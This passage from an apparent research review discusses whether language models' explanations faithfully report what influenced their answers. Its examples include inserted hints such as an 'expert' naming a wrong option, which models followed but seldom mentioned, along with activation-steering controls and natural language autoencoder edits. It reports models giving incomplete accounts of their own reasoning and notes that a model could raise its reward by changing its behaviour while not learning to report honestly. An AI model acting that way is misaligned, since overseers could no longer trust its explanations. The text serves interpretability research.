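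The model receives a reward if it mentions an insertion that changed its answer or leaves out one that didn't, so mentioning every insertion doesn't earn the most reward. Cheah and colleagues measure success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. For two models with about 8 billion parameters, this correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. If half of all insertions change the answer and the explanations mention half of all insertions, a correlation of 0.664 means that the explanations correctly mention or leave out about 83% of them.

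The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, where correlations reached 0.691, but much less to new kinds of insertion. Of the two models trained on random words, one improved somewhat on phrases that stated the user's opinion and the other didn't. Training on opinions didn't help with random words. So a hospital could not assume that a model trained to disclose the effect of one kind of change would disclose the effects of others.

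Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. The correlation between the predictions and the results rose above 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention these influences in their explanations, so recognising an influence and reporting it seem to be separate skills.

A model could increase this agreement, and so its reward, either by learning to report what influences it or by becoming less sensitive to insertions that it tends to leave out of its explanations. The second changes the behaviour that the explanation describes. Comparing how often insertions change the answer before and after training would help to distinguish the two.

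### Does the explanation draw on the cause?

A doctor may reread a patient's file and correctly guess that smoking was the reason for a model's answer. A language model may explain its own answers in the same way. Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that behavioural tests can't settle whether an explanation reuses the information that produced the answer or reconstructs a plausible reason afterwards.

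He added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When he asked for reasons afterwards, three of the four models he tested attributed their answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The expert's opinion may have had no effect on these explanations, or it may have influenced them without being mentioned.

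Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models while they explained their answers. In the strongest case, he found a direction in the internal activity that almost perfectly identified which option the expert had named. Changing the activity along this direction affected the start of the explanation. A random direction with similar geometry had a smaller effect, which would usually count as success. But he also ran the same search on data with scrambled labels, and the resulting direction produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which option the expert had named.

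One model passed such a comparison on one measure, but the changes Eftekharizadeh compared were unequal in size, which could explain the difference. He concludes only that the connection is unproven, since an explanation could draw on the expert's opinion in a way his tests missed.

An explanation can be correct even if the model guessed it. If replacing "smoker" with "non-smoker" in the file changes the answer, the model is right to say that smoking made a difference. Whether it guessed matters when nobody has tested the explanation this way, because a plausible guess is most likely to be wrong when the model does something implausible. The finding that models explain their own answers better than other models can is some evidence that they aren't purely guessing, but it doesn't show how they produce their explanations.

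A newer method, the *natural language autoencoder*, lets researchers edit an explanation and feed it back into the model. It uses one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in words and another to turn the description back into an internal state. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards descriptions from which the state can be rebuilt, whether or not they are true. In one test they discuss, the model planned, according to the description, to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Changing this to "mouse" and adding the resulting difference to the model's state made it end the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld note that the edit in such tests may work like a new instruction, so the model's response doesn't prove that the original description was right.

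*VERS* (2026) describes a similar test on reasoning text. The experimenters edited the description of a model's state between two paragraphs, added the resulting difference to the state, and recorded whether the next paragraph began with doubt.

| Change to the state | Doubt after an ordinary point | Doubt at a point where the model had gone on to write "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
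| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random change of the same size | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Given Eftekharizadeh's results, a random change is a weak comparison for an edit towards doubt. An edit towards continuing is a better one, because it went through the same two copies of the model but had a different meaning. At ordinary points, doubt was more than five times as common after an edit towards doubt as after an edit towards continuing. The meaning of the edited text therefore affected what the model wrote next, although the original description could still have been wrong about why the model was going to continue.
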